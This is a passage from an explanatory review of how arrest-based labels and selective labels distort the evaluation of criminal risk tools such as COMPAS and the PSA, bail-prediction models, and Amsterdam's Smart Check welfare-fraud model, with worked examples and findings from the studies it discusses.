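| None | 29% | 60% | 59% |
| 23%, as for White defendants with no new arrest | 23% | 54% | 67% |
| 52%, as for White defendants with a new arrest | 16% | 48% | 77% |
| All | 5% | 37% | 94% |
| *Black defendants, as recorded* | *45%* | *28%* | *63%* |

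No row reaches the Black defendants' error rates, so equal reoffending would not have produced equal errors. In most cases the disparities would be worse than ProPublica reported. The gaps in false positive and false negative rates both grow if COMPAS flagged between 23% and 52% of the hidden reoffenders. The false positive gap shrinks only below that range, and the false negative gap shrinks only above it.

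Northpointe's defence would also be weaker if COMPAS flagged more than about 33 of the 294, because a flagged White defendant would then be more likely to have reoffended than a flagged Black defendant. In the third row, 77% of flagged White defendants reoffended, compared with 63% of flagged Black defendants.

These results rest on two assumptions that the paper calls implausible. The first is that some reoffenders escape arrest but everyone with a new arrest did reoffend. The second is that every Black defendant who reoffended was arrested. The paper suggests reading α as the additional hidden reoffending among White defendants, but the numbers change if both groups have hidden reoffenders. If 12% of Black defendants had also reoffended without an arrest, their actual false positive rate could be anywhere from 27% to 60%, which overlaps with the White range. A conclusion about the gap would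 then need assumptions about who escaped arrest in each group.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in how the journalists built their two-year dataset had raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake barely affected the false positive and false negative rates, which ProPublica relied on, but it did affect the predictive values, which Northpointe relied on.

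Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova also asked how many hidden reoffenders it would take to overturn a finding of calibration. Twenty would be enough if all of them were White defendants with a score of 8, where the two groups' rearrest rates already differed most. When the researchers limited how many could have the same score, it took 30. These are worst cases, and the researchers expect real hidden reoffenders to be spread over the whole range of scores. Still, a result that 20 people with the right scores could reverse is weak evidence that a tool predicts crime equally well for both groups. Hidden reoffenders also make the AUC uncertain. With 12% hidden, the AUC for White defendants could be anything from 0.51, barely better than chance, to 0.84.

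A second dataset, on people sentenced in Pennsylvania between 2004 and 2006, posed the reverse problem. A score the researchers built from it overestimated the risk of rearrest for White offenders, but it would be calibrated for reoffending if just 6.9% of White reoffenders had escaped arrest. An agency that adjusted the score to fit the arrest data could therefore introduce a bias against Black offenders while believing it had removed one against White offenders.

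Correcting for fairness on arrest data can sometimes help. The researchers trained two models on the Broward data with methods designed to equalise error rates, and compared them with COMPAS and an ordinary model. Even if hidden reoffenders made up as much as 20% of White defendants, the error rates of COMPAS and the ordinary model could not be equal, whichever defendants the hidden reoffenders were. The error rates of the two adjusted models could be equal once the hidden share passed 8%. In an example by Wang, Liu and Levy, by contrast, equalising error rates on faulty labels harmed both groups.

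### Which offenders police arrest

The bounds do not reveal whether White offenders really do escape arrest more often. The evidence varies with the type of crime.

Drug arrests appear to overstate offending by Black people relative to White people, as the COMPAS example assumes. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova cite surveys suggesting that White people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. Police have wide discretion over drug offences and find many of them by searching for them, so arrest numbers depend heavily on where they patrol. A study of Seattle found that concentrating police in certain areas raised arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs.

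A victim usually reports a violent crime, and police have less discretion to ignore it than they have with other crimes. Researchers have often treated arrests for violent crime as the least biased measure available, partly because the racial mix of violent offenders whom victims describe in surveys roughly matches the mix among people arrested.

Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined that assumption using police records from 16 states between 2007 and 2016. They kept nearly 3.5 million incidents, mostly simple assaults, that had one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White. For every type of crime, police were more likely to make an arrest when the offender was White. The gap was widest for robbery, where police made an arrest in 36% of incidents with a White offender and 19% of those with a Black offender, and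 for aggravated assault, where the figures were 62% and 44%. For simple assault they were 57% and 43%. The differences were small for murder and rape.

Much of this gap comes from geography. Police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis, where 89% of the offenders were Black, and in 54% in Nashville, where 57% were Black. Within each city, Black and White offenders had similar arrest rates. But about half of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders happened in Memphis, compared with 5% of those with White offenders, so the statewide gap is 20 points.

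The paper offers two explanations for low arrest rates in places with many Black offenders. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. Neither would mean that police are lenient towards Black offenders out of goodwill. Differences in how departments record incidents could also contribute, and these causes cannot be separated with the available data.

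Police records also leave out crimes that nobody reported. In *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records*, Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023) adjusted for this using a national survey that asks people whether they have been victims of crime and whether the police knew. They used the survey to estimate how likely a crime was to reach the police, given its type, the injuries, the people involved and other details. They then weighted each police record by the inverse of that probability. For example, if victims report half of the crimes of a certain kind, each recorded crime of that kind counts as two.

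| Offence (Black offenders / White offenders) | Reported to police | Arrests per reported crime | Arrests per crime committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 55% / 51% | 17% / 33% | 9% / 17% |
| Aggravated assault | 63% / 60% | 40% / 56% | 25% / 34% |
| Simple assault | 47% / 45% | 38% / 50% | 18% / 22% |
| Sex offences | 21% / 19% | 22% / 24% | 5% / 5% |

Across all four types, 21% of crimes by White offenders and 17% of crimes by Black offenders led to an arrest. The standard errors are 7 and 5 points, so this difference could easily be due to chance. Among crimes with similar characteristics, the gap disappeared for every type except robbery, where White offenders still had 23% higher odds of arrest.

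Even these adjusted comparisons are unstable. In the 2021 study, White offenders tended to have higher arrest odds than Black offenders when the victim was White, but the difference shrank or reversed when the victim was Black. The later study found the opposite pattern for assaults, with a difference close to zero when the victim was White and large when the victim was Black. Both teams warn that their regression models are misspecified, so any single estimate of the effect of race depends on which crimes are in the sample.

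So the assumption behind the COMPAS bounds is reasonable for drug offences and doubtful for robbery and assault. The general COMPAS label combines all of these offences with misdemeanours such as driving with an expired licence. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), a law article, asserts that COMPAS is unbiased as a measure of rearrest and "biased as a measure of reoffense". The evidence supports the claim of bias for the minor offences that make up most arrests, but hardly supports it for violent crime alone.

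The share of crimes that lead to an arrest also differs from the share of reoffenders who are never arrested. A reoffender stays hidden only if police arrest them for none of their new crimes. If each crime independently had a 20% chance of leading to arrest, someone who committed one crime would avoid arrest 80% of the time, while someone who committed five would avoid it only about a third of the time. A researcher would need to know how often people offend to convert one share into the other, but the police data do not identify individual offenders.

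Arrest data can distort risk estimates by place and type of crime as well as by race. A tool trained on Tennessee's arrests would underestimate the risk posed by people in Memphis. It would also tend to underestimate the risk posed by people likely to commit sex offences, since only about one such crime in twenty leads to an arrest.

### How a better forecast of arrest can be a worse forecast of crime

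Developers who cannot observe crime may predict arrests instead. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that making a model better at predicting arrests can make it worse at predicting crimes.

Two people might each have three past arrests, but one lives where police catch half of all offences and the other where they catch one in ten. The first person's record suggests about six offences and the second's about thirty. If past conduct predicts future conduct, the first person is less likely to reoffend. Yet that person may well be more likely to be arrested again, because police there catch a larger share of offences. A model trained on arrests will use the neighbourhood to raise the first person's risk score, when it should lower it.

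The theorem makes this exact. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy, X the features already in the model and Z the feature that a developer is thinking of adding. The simple model predicts Ŷ_X = E[Y′ | X], and the complex one predicts Ŷ_XZ = E[Y′ | X, Z]. Their mean squared errors on the true outcome differ by

E[(Ŷ_XZ − Y)²] − E[(Ŷ_X − Y)²] = G − 2 E[Cov(Ŷ_XZ, Y | X)],

where G = E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)].

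G is the improvement in predicting the proxy. It equals the average squared amount by which Z moves the predictions, so it is never negative. The covariance term measures whether the predictions move with the true outcome among people with the same X. If they move opposite to the true outcome, or their movements are unrelated to it, the right-hand side is positive and the complex model is worse at predicting crime, by an amount that grows with the improvement in predicting arrests.

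When the proxy is the true outcome, the covariance term equals G and the expression becomes −G, which matches the usual rule that more information helps. The paper shows that this rule also holds if the proxy differs from the truth only by independent noise. In general, adding Z helps only if the covariance is more than half of G.

A simpler test applies to a single feature that enters the model linearly. The developer should leave the feature out if, among people with the same X, it is correlated with the proxy but is either uncorrelated with the true outcome or correlated with it in the opposite direction. The developer can measure the correlation with the proxy from arrest data. The correlation with the true outcome involves unrecorded crime, so the developer has to argue for it from knowledge of policing and offending.

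The researchers illustrate this with a simulation in which they know everyone's behaviour. Each simulated person has levels of criminal behaviour and arrests in two periods, and a neighbourhood value that represents how heavily police patrol there. Arrests depend on both behaviour and neighbourhood. The simple model predicts later arrests from earlier ones, and the complex model also uses neighbourhood. The complex model predicted arrests better at every setting. It also predicted behaviour better when neighbourhood had a strong effect on behaviour, but the simple model predicted behaviour better when that effect was small or absent.

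Their first case study uses 25,918 real felony arrests from a large American county between 2013 and 2019. The simple model used each person's age and number of past arrests, and the complex one also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. The rearrests were real, but the researchers had to simulate the true offending. They gave each person a probability of reoffending that depended on age, past arrests and a coefficient ρ for the district, and varied ρ from −2 to 2. The simple model had the higher AUC for crime when ρ was negative, and the complex one did when ρ was sufficiently positive. The real value of ρ can't be determined from the county's records. The case study therefore shows what a developer would have to believe to include location, but it doesn't show whether location would harm an actual tool.

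The second case study comes closer to a real test because it uses the health-cost data, which include a measure of later illness. Two models predicted future cost, one from 150 features and the other from 128 that left out past spending and demographics. Regardless of how many places the programme had, the smaller model found more patients who later had at least three chronic diseases, and selected more Black patients. The public data are a synthetic version of the hospital's records, designed to preserve their main patterns.

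Many criminal risk tools leave out location, though COMPAS asks defendants whether there is much crime in their neighbourhood. But the number of past arrests also reflects where a person lives, so leaving out location does not remove its influence. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) notes that evaluators often call rearrest tools objective because two people of the same age and gender with the same arrest record get the same prediction. That reasoning fails if one of them had to commit far more crimes to get that record.

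### COMPAS as a benchmark

After 2016, computer scientists adopted ProPublica's dataset as a standard test for new fairness methods. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), written by a group that included criminal justice researchers, argues that the dataset is unfit for this purpose. A benchmark needs correct labels, and this one treats rearrest as the true record of reoffending. Some researchers added artificial errors to the labels to test how well their methods handled them, treating the original labels as free of error.

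The label also fits the detention decision poorly. American courts accept few reasons for holding someone before trial, chiefly the risk of flight or violent crime. ProPublica counted any new arrest within two years, including arrests after the person's case had closed and pretrial release was no longer at issue. A complete record of crime would not fix that mismatch. Other pretrial tools have a similar problem when they measure flight by counting every missed court date, since people also miss court because of work, transport or scheduling.

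Later papers also adopted ProPublica's threshold. According to Northpointe's guide, medium and high scores attract more interest from supervision agencies, so the journalists counted both as flags. When they counted only high scores, Black defendants were three times as likely as White defendants to be wrongly flagged, rather than about twice as likely. The dataset also lacks outcomes that detention prevented, since a person in jail has little chance of a new arrest outside.

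Bao and colleagues blame publishing habits for the popularity of the COMPAS dataset. Authors sometimes run an extra experiment within a week to satisfy a reviewer, and COMPAS is free, covers real people and lists their race. Once an influential paper has used it, later papers have to use it too for comparison. Some manuscripts even treated "high risk" as the desirable result for a defendant because it is coded as the positive class in the data. The group advises researchers to use well-designed simulations for general tests of a method, and to work with criminal justice specialists if they want to draw conclusions about courts.

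### Recent attempts to validate risk tools

Newer validation studies still depend on official records. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, finds that risk tools have predictive power, but that studies usually check them against rearrest or new convictions and rarely discuss how the data were produced. It concludes that the evidence is too weak to establish which tools are most reliable or how they would perform outside the setting of each study. For British rearrest tools, *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* reports that the best model is just under 70% accurate at predicting arrests over one to two years.

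Some systems use a stricter label. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) studies RisCanvi, a tool used in Catalonia's prisons, and counts people as reoffending if they return to prison for a crime committed within five years of release. Requiring a return to prison should remove many mistaken arrests from the positives, which makes the assumption that errors run in one direction more plausible. It also hides more reoffenders, because anyone who receives a fine or another sentence outside prison counts as not reoffending. This makes α larger and the bounds wider.

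*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a test that does not require knowing the true outcome. The evaluator names one or more acceptable proxies, such as rearrest, and a forbidden quantity that the score must not predict, such as race. The evaluator then recalibrates the score separately for each and compares the prediction errors. The score passes if its error is reliably lower for every acceptable proxy than for the forbidden quantity. In a university admissions example, a model passed when the forbidden quantity was gender but failed when it was race. A failure is inconclusive because a valid score can also fail, but it gives developers a reason to re-examine what they are predicting.

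Coston also applies the test to criminal justice, mainly to show its limits. A risk score could pass by predicting rearrest better than it predicts race and still be wrong about who commits crimes, because the test doesn't check whether rearrest is an acceptable stand-in for crime. Checking that would require evidence from outside the arrest record. One source is studies that ask people in confidence about their own offending, but Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues point out that most of these studies cover young people in a few places, such as Philadelphia and the Phoenix area, and their findings may not apply to older defendants elsewhere.

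## Bail decisions, where the outcomes of detained people are never seen

After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail until the case ends. The judge has to guess what the person would do if released, mainly whether they would return to court and whether they would commit a new crime. Someone in jail cannot miss a court date and has little chance of a new arrest, so even a complete record of crime would not show whether judges guessed right about the many people they detain.

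Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A developer can test a risk score only on defendants whom judges chose to release, and they are not a random sample of everyone arrested. The score's measured error rate may be right for them but badly wrong for the defendants judges detain.

### What 700 outcomes reveal about 1,000 defendants

Suppose a judge sees 1,000 defendants and releases 700. If 140 of those released miss court or are arrested again, the failure rate among released defendants is 20%. If the judge had released everyone, there would have been between 140 and 440 failures, depending on what the 300 detained people would have done, so the failure rate for the whole group would have been between 14% and 44%. Collecting a hundred times as many cases from the same judge would not narrow that range, because the same share of outcomes would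 be missing.

Imputation fills in the missing outcomes by assuming that detained defendants would have violated bail at the same rate as released defendants with the same age, charge and criminal record. This works if the judge decided from the file alone, but judges also see the defendant and hear the lawyers, so the people they detain may differ from those they release in ways the file doesn't record.

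Suppose 200 defendants have identical files, but 100 of them have a relative in court who promises to drive them to the next hearing. The judge releases those 100, and 10 miss the hearing. The judge detains the other 100, of whom 50 would have missed it. A model trained on the released defendants predicts a 10% risk for this kind of file, and a test on other released defendants confirms that rate. Imputing the same rate to the detained defendants gives a prediction of 20 missed hearings if all 200 were released, when the real number would be 60.

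The error can also go in the opposite direction. A judge who mistakes nervousness for guilt may detain people who are no riskier than those released, or even safer. An analyst cannot tell from the released defendants' records whether the judge made this mistake.

### Borrowing outcomes from lenient judges

Many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release far more people than others. A defendant whom a strict judge would have jailed may instead be released by a lenient one, so the outcome can be observed. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses this in a test called contraction. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied the same idea to New York City.

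In the same example, a second, more lenient judge receives another 1,000 defendants at random and releases 900, of whom 225 fail. Contraction then takes four steps.

1. Take the lenient judge's 900 released defendants, all of whom have an outcome on record.
2. Rank them by the risk that the model predicts from their files.
3. Remove the 200 with the highest predicted risk, as if the model had jailed them. This leaves 700, the number the strict judge released.
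4. Count the failures among those 700 and divide by the full caseload of 1,000.

Suppose that 105 of the remaining 700 failed.

| | Released | Failures | Failures as a share of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 225 | 22.5% |
| Strict judge | 700 | 140 | 14.0% |
| Lenient judge, then the model | 700 | 105 | 10.5% |

Compared with the lenient judge, the strict judge jails 200 more people and has 85 fewer failures. The model also jails 200 more people than the lenient judge, but has 120 fewer failures. Nobody had to guess an outcome, because every person the model "jailed" had actually been released.

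Contraction achieves this certainty only by making a lenient judge stricter, so it cannot test what would happen if the model freed someone whom even the lenient judge detained. The last row of the table also reflects the judge's decisions as well as the model's, because the judge screens out 100 people before the model evaluates anyone. If the judge's private impressions were good, the judge deserves some of the credit for the 10.5%.

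### What the New York study found

Kleinberg and colleagues used arrests from 2008 to 2013. Their main sample had 554,689 defendants. Judges released about 74% of them, and about 15% of those released missed a court date. New York law at the time required judges to consider only the risk of flight, so Kleinberg and colleagues used failure to appear as their main outcome, although they call it "crime" in the abstract.

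The researchers sorted judges into five groups by leniency. The second most lenient group jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient group, and its failure rate was 9.9% lower. Using the model to choose which of the most lenient group's released defendants to jail would have cut the failure rate by 20.1% for the same increase in jailing. A 9.9% cut would have required jailing only 2.8 percentage points more defendants.

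The best-known figures come from a broader simulation, in which the model ranked all defendants and its ranking alone determined who was released. Failures fell by up to 24.7% with no change in the number jailed, or jailing fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in failures. These estimates are less secure than the contraction results because some of the people released in the simulation had actually been jailed, so what they would have done had to be imputed. Kleinberg and colleagues tested what would happen if those people were riskier than their files suggested, and still found gains.

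Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those released missed court. This finding requires no imputation, because the outcomes of released defendants are observed. Private information may explain why judges released some high-risk defendants and not others, but the ones they released still did badly.

All the comparisons between judges require cases to be assigned randomly, or nearly so, within the same court and period. They also assume that release has the same effect whichever judge orders it. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* discusses this condition for studies that use judge assignment to estimate the effects of detention. In those studies, a judge should influence later outcomes only through the decision under study. If lenient judges also order closer supervision, the defendants they release may fail less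 often than the same people would if a strict judge had released them.

The same paper describes a second condition, monotonicity, which holds when a strict judge would detain everyone a more lenient judge detains. Contraction can compare totals without this condition. But a judge who is strict on drug cases and lenient on assaults would violate it, and the 85 failures in the example would then be a net figure rather than a count for 200 identifiable extra detentions.

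### Aims that the label leaves out

Kleinberg and colleagues warn that judges may care about more than the outcome the model predicts, and their abstract mentions violent crime and racial inequity. If a man has attended every hearing but has threatened his partner, a judge who jails him because of the threat looks mistaken when the label counts only missed hearings.

To test this, the researchers checked other outcomes. All categories of crime, including violent crime, fell in their simulations, and these gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities in jailing. This answers the objection for aims that the data record. But a judge may also hesitate to jail somebody who would lose a job or leave a child without care, and court files rarely record such things. The researchers also used arrests to measure crime, and arrest records are a flawed measure of it.

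Later work by Ashesh Rambachan found mistakes more directly, estimating that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic errors when predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Because this is a minimum, the other judges may make such errors too.

### How far judge assignment can fill the gap

Lenient judges also help estimate how many people would fail if everyone were released. The lenient judge in the example has 225 known failures and 100 unknown outcomes, so the failure rate would be between 22.5% and 32.5%. This range is much narrower than the strict judge's 14% to 44%, and it applies to both caseloads because cases are assigned randomly.

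*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* describes a hypothetical judge who is randomly assigned cases and releases nearly everybody. The failure rate among the people this judge releases would be almost exactly the rate for all defendants. Where no such judge exists, researchers can extrapolate from real judges. For example, if 20% of released defendants fail under a judge who releases 70%, and 25% fail under a judge who releases 90%, a straight line through those points reaches 27.5% at full release. Extending the line past the most lenient judge is an assumption, though a modest one if some judges already release almost everyone. The paper needs the average failure rate for all defendants of each race to test whether judges treat Black and White defendants differently when their actual risk is the same.

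Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, work out when judge assignment can give an exact answer. Let D be 1 if the judge releases the defendant, Y be 1 if the defendant fails, Z be the judge, and X the recorded features. For people with the same X, their formula for the failure rate if all were released is

Cov(DY, Z | X) / Cov(D, Z | X).

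With two judges, this is the difference in failures divided by the difference in releases. If all the defendants in the example had the same file, the formula would give (225 − 140) / (900 − 700), or 42.5%. That cannot be right, because the rate can be at most 32.5% given the lenient judge's records.

The formula fails here because it requires the judge's identity to affect release in a way unrelated to hidden risk. The extra people lenient judges release would have to be no riskier, on average, than other defendants with the same file. In the example they are much riskier, as one would expect if judges have any skill. Chen and colleagues prove their formula correct only under this condition, and they describe such conditions as overly strong. When the condition fails, they derive the tightest possible range for the error rate and train models to perform well across it. Their method still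 uses only past data, and no judge has to act on the model's advice.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Comparing a model's choices with a judge's does not show what happens when the judge sees the model's advice. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) presented what it calls the first real-world field experiment on that question, in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data from 1,891 first-arrest cases.

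The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores a defendant's risk of missing court, new criminal activity and new violent criminal activity. It uses age and nine factors from the person's criminal history, but not race or gender. A fixed formula combines the scores with local considerations to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which is release without a deposit. For each case, the researchers decided at random, with equal odds, whether the judge would see the scores and recommendation. Defendants did not know whether the judge would see them.

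Some people given cash bail paid it and went home, while some given signature bonds stayed in jail because another authority had asked to hold them. Because cash bail and detention are not the same, the missing outcome in this trial is what someone given cash bail would have done if given a signature bond instead.

| | Judge did not see the PSA (943 cases) | Judge saw the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
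| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Only the PSA recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Only the judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), but the judge still went against it in about a quarter of cases. Overall use of cash bail hardly changed, from 25.2% to 25.6%.

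Ben-Michael and colleagues tested whether the judge made fewer mistakes of two kinds: giving a signature bond to someone who then misbehaves, and requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved without it. Only the first kind is visible in court records, but the trial can still measure how much the second changes. Because cases were randomised, the share of people who would behave on a signature bond is the same in both groups, apart from chance. If the judge who sees the scores gives signature bonds to 10 more of these people per 1,000 cases, then 10 fewer must have received needless cash bail. This method measures the difference between the groups, but it cannot show how many cash bail decisions were needless in either group, or which ones.

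In a commentary on the study, D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, shows that the result reduces to two familiar quantities. Let A be the share of all defendants released, F the share released who then fail, and ℓ the harm of a needless detention compared with that of one failure. The difference in total harm between two randomised groups is

(1 + ℓ) × (difference in F) − ℓ × (difference in A).

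The two judges in the earlier example can represent two such groups. Moving from the strict judge to the lenient one raises F by 8.5 points and A by 20, which changes harm by 8.5 − 11.5ℓ. The lenient judge therefore does less harm if a needless detention is more than about three quarters as bad as a failure. The court has to set that weight because error rates don't include it.

In Dane County, seeing the recommendation produced no statistically significant change in either kind of mistake, for any of the three outcomes. The estimates were fairly precise, so a large improvement is unlikely. But they come from one county, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present the interim results as an illustration of their method rather than the trial's final findings.

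Ben-Michael and colleagues also define a mistake narrowly. They count cash bail as correct for anyone who would fail on a signature bond, even someone who would have failed on cash bail too. Separating the failures that bail would prevent from those it would not requires stronger assumptions, which they chose to avoid.

### What the trial implies about following the score

The trial had no group in which the PSA decided alone, so the error rate of PSA-only decisions can only be bounded. The uncertainty comes from people to whom the judge gave cash bail but the PSA would have given a signature bond. With data from a single group, the width of the bounds is (1 + ℓ) times these people's share of all cases. Their share was 9.4% in the group where the judge worked without the PSA, so if both kinds of mistake count equally (ℓ = 1), the range is about 19 percentage points wide. D'Amour explains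 how combining outcomes from both groups narrows the range more than comparing the PSA with either group separately.

Even with this uncertainty, the PSA alone would have imposed needless bail substantially more often than the judge did, probably because it recommended cash bail more often. In the table, the judge, without seeing the PSA, gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom it recommended cash bail, and cash bail to only 89 for whom it recommended a signature bond. Only 5% of defendants in the trial had a new violent offence recorded, so most of the 195 would not have needed bail to prevent one. The PSA's total error rate for violent offences was also significantly higher than the judge's. A large language model that the researchers tried in place of the judge also did worse than the judge, though the model dates from 2024 or earlier.

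The apparent conflict with the New York study, in which a model outperformed judges, may partly reflect a difference in what was compared. Kleinberg and colleagues held the jailing rate fixed and asked who should be in jail, while the PSA's formula recommended bail for more than a third of defendants and the judge imposed it on a quarter. Some of the formula's errors therefore come from where officials set its threshold, and a formula can rank defendants usefully even if its threshold is poorly set. The New York model was also trained on local records and used different information.

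Judges elsewhere have overridden scores that recommended more release. According to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), Kentucky's release rate among low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points after risk assessment became mandatory if judges had always followed the scores. The actual rise was far smaller. Error rates from a validation study could not have predicted this, because the size of the rise depended on how often judges followed the scores.

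Overrides could still be valuable if judges knew when the score was wrong. Ben-Michael and colleagues examined cases with each recommendation separately and found no clear sign that the judge overrode the PSA correctly. The Kentucky figure measures only compliance, not how many of the people judges kept in jail would have failed if released.

### Evaluation without random assignment

Most agencies have neither a trial nor randomly assigned decision-makers, and recent methods differ in what they use instead. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the best combinations of accuracy and fairness that an algorithm could achieve. If the judge saw information that the algorithm lacks, the method gives only a range for some of these combinations. Exact estimates require that everyone have some chance of release and that, among people with the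 same file, release be unrelated to the outcome. The second requirement fails if judges respond to something missing from the file, such as a relative in the courtroom, that also predicts the outcome.

An intermediate approach is to assume a limit on how much the hidden information could matter. *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (2026) considers caseworkers who learn something in conversation and never log it. Ordinary scores then give too little priority to people whom caseworkers helped because of unrecorded troubles. The paper's method trains a score to do well in the worst case within the assumed limit. That limit comes partly from specialists' knowledge of the field, and if it is set too low, the score is less robust to hidden information than it appears.

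A county that adopts a risk score from elsewhere also has to allow for differences between its defendants and those in the original data, as well as for the outcomes missing from that data because judges detained people. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) treats the two problems together, because a change in population that seems to do little harm to the score's performance among people with known outcomes can make it much worse among those whose outcomes are unknown.

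Doctors face an extreme version of this problem after a cardiac arrest, when their prognosis can determine whether anyone finds out if the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) proposes scoring a model in the usual way on patients whose outcome is certain, and against experts' guesses on the rest. Keeping the two results separate is sensible because the model and the experts can agree and both be wrong.

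Lenders have the same gap in their records, because they never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. D'Amour encountered this problem while advising a company that made small loans. The company could easily check a model that was stricter than its loan officers, since it had repayment data for every loan the model would have refused. It had no such data for applicants whom only the model would have approved. A default costs the lender money, while a needless rejection mostly hurts the applicant and never appears in the lender's accounts.

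A lender can, however, learn some of the missing outcomes by approving a few applications it would normally refuse. To choose which outcomes to reveal, *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates the range of possible losses in the worst cases, then ranks hidden outcomes by how much revealing each one would reduce uncertainty, relative to the cost. For a lender, that cost is mainly bad debt. A court that released people to learn what they would do would put possible victims at risk.

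## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model, in testing and in its pilot

Between 2019 and 2023 the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), a model to decide which welfare applications its enforcement staff should investigate. The city compared the model's errors across groups on recent applications, changed the model in response, and repeated the comparison on live cases. Rotterdam and the French benefits agency CNAF told journalists that they had never run such tests on their own models.

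Most of the figures come from *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Data protection law prevented the city from handing over individual records. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, also by Lighthouse Reports, describes how the journalists instead sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, but the differences did not change the findings.

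Amsterdam had reason to be careful, because Dutch officials using a risk algorithm had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of defrauding the childcare benefits system. The national government resigned over the scandal in 2021. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city aimed to keep vulnerable people out of debt rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible, since anyone who receives too much benefit has to pay back the excess.

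### What the label recorded

A caseworker in Amsterdam reads each new welfare application and sends any that look wrong to the enforcement department. Smart Check was meant to take over this first screening. The city wanted it to send fewer people for investigation than caseworkers did, and to be right about more of them.

The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature so that staff can see what raised or lowered a score. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features such as postcodes that could reveal a person's ethnic group. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

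The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, each labelled as "investigation-worthy" or not. This label is broader than fraud because it includes honest mistakes, and the city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If staff had been quicker to see a problem in a foreign applicant's file, the model would have learned the same tendency.

The training cases were also unusual because caseworkers had already picked them out as suspicious. More than half were positive, while the old process flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. As with bail, labels existed only for people selected by an earlier decision.

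### One gap on four measures

The first model's errors differed by nationality, and which group came off worse depended on the measure.

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrong among those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |

Three rows of the table show worse results for non-Dutch applicants, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake. As in the COMPAS dispute, this is because the two groups had different rates of recorded positives. Dividing the last row by the false positive rate gives the share of each group with nothing to investigate, about 40% of non-Dutch applicants and 53% of Dutch applicants. The city had therefore labelled roughly 60% and 47% as worth investigating. The model also missed more of the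 Dutch positives, about 56% compared with 41% of the non-Dutch ones.

This analysis assumes that the labels are correct. If staff wrongly labelled some non-Dutch applicants as worth investigating, then some flags counted as correct in the table were mistakes, and the 33.33% figure is too low.

The city chose to equalise the last row, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share. Officials reasoned that the main harm the model could do was to cause an investigation without cause, and they wanted every group to bear the same burden. They rejected the third row because they thought it focused too narrowly on how efficient the model's predictions were.

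That harm can be considerable. Investigators may ask applicants for bank statements, summon them to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced, and payments may be delayed in the meantime. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by Lighthouse, Trouw and MIT Technology Review, quotes Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city and former fraud investigator. By his figures, more than half of the investigations of applications find no wrongdoing, which can mean that the city has "wrongly harassed people".

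The false positive share is easier to calculate too, because the city only has to check the applications that the model flags. A false positive rate also requires knowing how many unflagged applications were in order, and nobody investigates those thoroughly.

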